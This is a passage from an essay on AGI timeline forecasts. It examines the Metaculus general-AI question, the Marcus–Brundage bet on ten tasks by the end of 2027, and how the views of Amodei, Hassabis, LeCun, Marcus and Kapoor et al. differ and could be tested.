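Forecasts made in December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026 each put the weaker level about two years away. AI improved enormously over those 18 months, so slow progress is a poor explanation for why the date kept moving back. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February, Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, by GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which left only the 1984 Atari game. His count doesn't meet the requirement that a single system pass every test, although any leading model of 2026 could presumably pass those three. The date may now depend largely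 on when someone has a chatbot play the game and publishes the result.

In February 2025, the forecast date for general AI was April 2030. It then slipped by about three years, but was back at April 2030 in December 2026, so the surprises in mathematics and programming had no lasting effect on it. This makes more sense if forecasters expect the model car to be the last test AI passes, since skill at mathematics doesn't help a robot assemble small parts.

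Some critics think the general question is too easy because most of its tasks are short, so an AI might pass them all and still be unable to run a project that takes months. Defenders reply that one system has to pass all four tasks without special training for them, and that such a system could probably do much else. Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 76% chance that the system that meets the criteria won't seem general enough to call AGI (Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*). But very few people have traded on that market, and its creator will decide the outcome.

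The question is also too hard, because an AI that outperformed every lawyer, programmer and scientist would not count if no robot could build the car. People who forecast the written criteria should therefore give a different date from people who forecast their own idea of AGI, and the median combines both kinds of forecast.

Another Metaculus question suggests that the capability levels do get mixed. In the second half of 2026, forecasters expected superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, which would put it in about January 2030, ten months before the date they gave for general AI on the same page (Metaculus). Medians from separate questions can't strictly be added together, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, the order makes sense only if a superintelligence doesn't have to be able to assemble a model car, as the general AI question requires.

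Manifold also has a copy of the general question with identical criteria. In April 2026, its expected date was 2036 (Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*). This may differ from the Metaculus date partly because an expected date is an average, which a few very late forecasts can push back.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, used a bet to make their AI capability level checkable. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and they agree that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

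| Who can do them | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that computers can check |

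If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is

20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%.

If the ten tasks were independent and equally difficult, Brundage would need a chance of about 89% on each. Both men pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so the stakes are the choice of charity and their reputations. Forecasters were less confident than Brundage, and in January 2025 they gave him a 17% chance of winning (Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

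The terms avoid the Atari problem because AI can pass a task even if nobody has found it worthwhile to try. The judges decide whether the task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but ten separate systems wouldn't count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, including cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

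They had to tighten the wording almost at once. They replaced "arbitrary proofs" with 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The AI must convert all 20 correctly, and the papers may rely only on results already in computer-readable libraries or easily traced back to them. "Pulitzer-caliber" can't be made precise in the same way, because it depends on the judges' taste.

Brundage needs AI to succeed at no fewer than one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, because a system that fails at all three can pass at most seven tasks, too few for him to win. Marcus would therefore win even if a remarkably general model could follow any film, master any game, and write flawless software and legal briefs, but do none of these three.

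The judges do not seem to have published a ruling as of early December 2026. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus had predicted that no system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. AI has since made progress on several. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that Anthropic's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June 2026 after about 50 hours of play, though the game is old and has many guides online. GPT-6 Astra helped formalize the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and the mathematics task requires that kind of work. If the proof holds up, it is also the best argument so far that AI has completed the discovery task, but the judges would have to decide whether it was "paradigm-shifting" science and how much people had helped.

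### What five views refer to

Prominent people who seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive often have different levels in mind. Amodei wrote about "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Todd reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke about AGI early that year. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave his estimate in October 2024, when he was still chief AI scientist at Meta. Marcus's position comes from the wager and from an older challenge to Musk's expectation of AGI by 2029, made in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022).

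In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organizations will determine how fast its effects occur. Narayanan and Kapoor had already developed part of this view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

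| Person | Level meant | Date given | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "Powerful AI": smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, a "country of geniuses in a datacentre" | Possibly within one or two years, possibly much later (January 2026) | AI has kept improving steadily with scale, and now helps to build its successors |
| Hassabis | AGI: all the cognitive abilities people have | "Could arrive in 5 years" (early 2026) | Models are uneven and can't keep learning, so they may need another breakthrough or two |
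| LeCun | Human-level AI that understands the physical world, remembers, reasons and plans | Years, if not a decade (October 2024) | Language models learn from text and lack a working model of the world |
| Marcus | AGI, tested by varied tasks | Bet against 2027 (December 2024) and against 2029 (2022) | Language models still invent facts and make basic errors |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | No single level | None (November 2026) | Institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves |

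Amodei's and Hassabis's forecasts are closer than their reputations suggest. Hassabis's five-year forecast from early 2026 runs to 2031, which is compatible with Amodei's "possibly much later". LeCun's decade ends in 2034, only three years after that. He disagrees with them mostly about method, since he expects success to come from systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

Amodei has been early before. In 2023 he expected something much like AGI within two to three years, a period that ended in 2026, according to a reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's original article. Supporters could point to AI's results in mathematics and call the forecast nearly right. Nobody can rule that out without a list from 2023 of the tasks the predicted system should be able to do.

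### What 2027 could settle

The wager will probably have a clear result, although the judges may take months, and whether the count is seven tasks or eight could depend on one screenplay. Someone could settle the weaker Metaculus question in an afternoon by running the Atari test on a model that passes the other tests.

Amodei's estimate is harder to refute because he said only that powerful AI might arrive in 2027, which would not be wrong even if it doesn't. The same is true of Hassabis's forecast, which says "could". Todd instead gave a probability of about 25% that AI able to automate AI research would arrive before 2029, and a long series of such forecasts could be scored.

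Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 5%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, that is only weak evidence against the first forecaster, because the second gave that outcome less than twice the probability (95% compared with 50%). Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should then give about 66% credence to the second and 34% to the first. AGI's arrival would be much stronger evidence, since the first forecaster gave it ten times the probability that the second did.

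LeCun's argument about method could continue no matter when AI reaches human level. If a system that grew out of language models gets there in 2027, he can ask whether text prediction or what developers added to it was responsible. Marcus could ask the same question. He expects "pure" language models to keep inventing facts but allows that other architectures may do better (Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*), and few leading systems are still pure in that sense.

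Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view would be tested if AI became able to do whole jobs to an employer's standard. Their view would gain support if companies then took years to reorganize around AI, and lose support if office employment fell rapidly. Metaculus forecasters gave a 6% chance that employment in finance and professional services in the US will drop by more than 1% in any single month before 2030 (Metaculus). But if AI is still failing at whole jobs at the end of 2027, slow adoption won't show whether institutions or AI's limited capabilities slowed it.

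Forecasts about specific tasks avoid much of this. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher lists tasks from his own job and estimates when AI will do each well enough for him to use the result. He gave AI a 10% chance of correctly rebuilding the interactive web page for a complex economic model on the first attempt by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. He can test this forecast by asking AI to build the page and checking whether the numbers are right.
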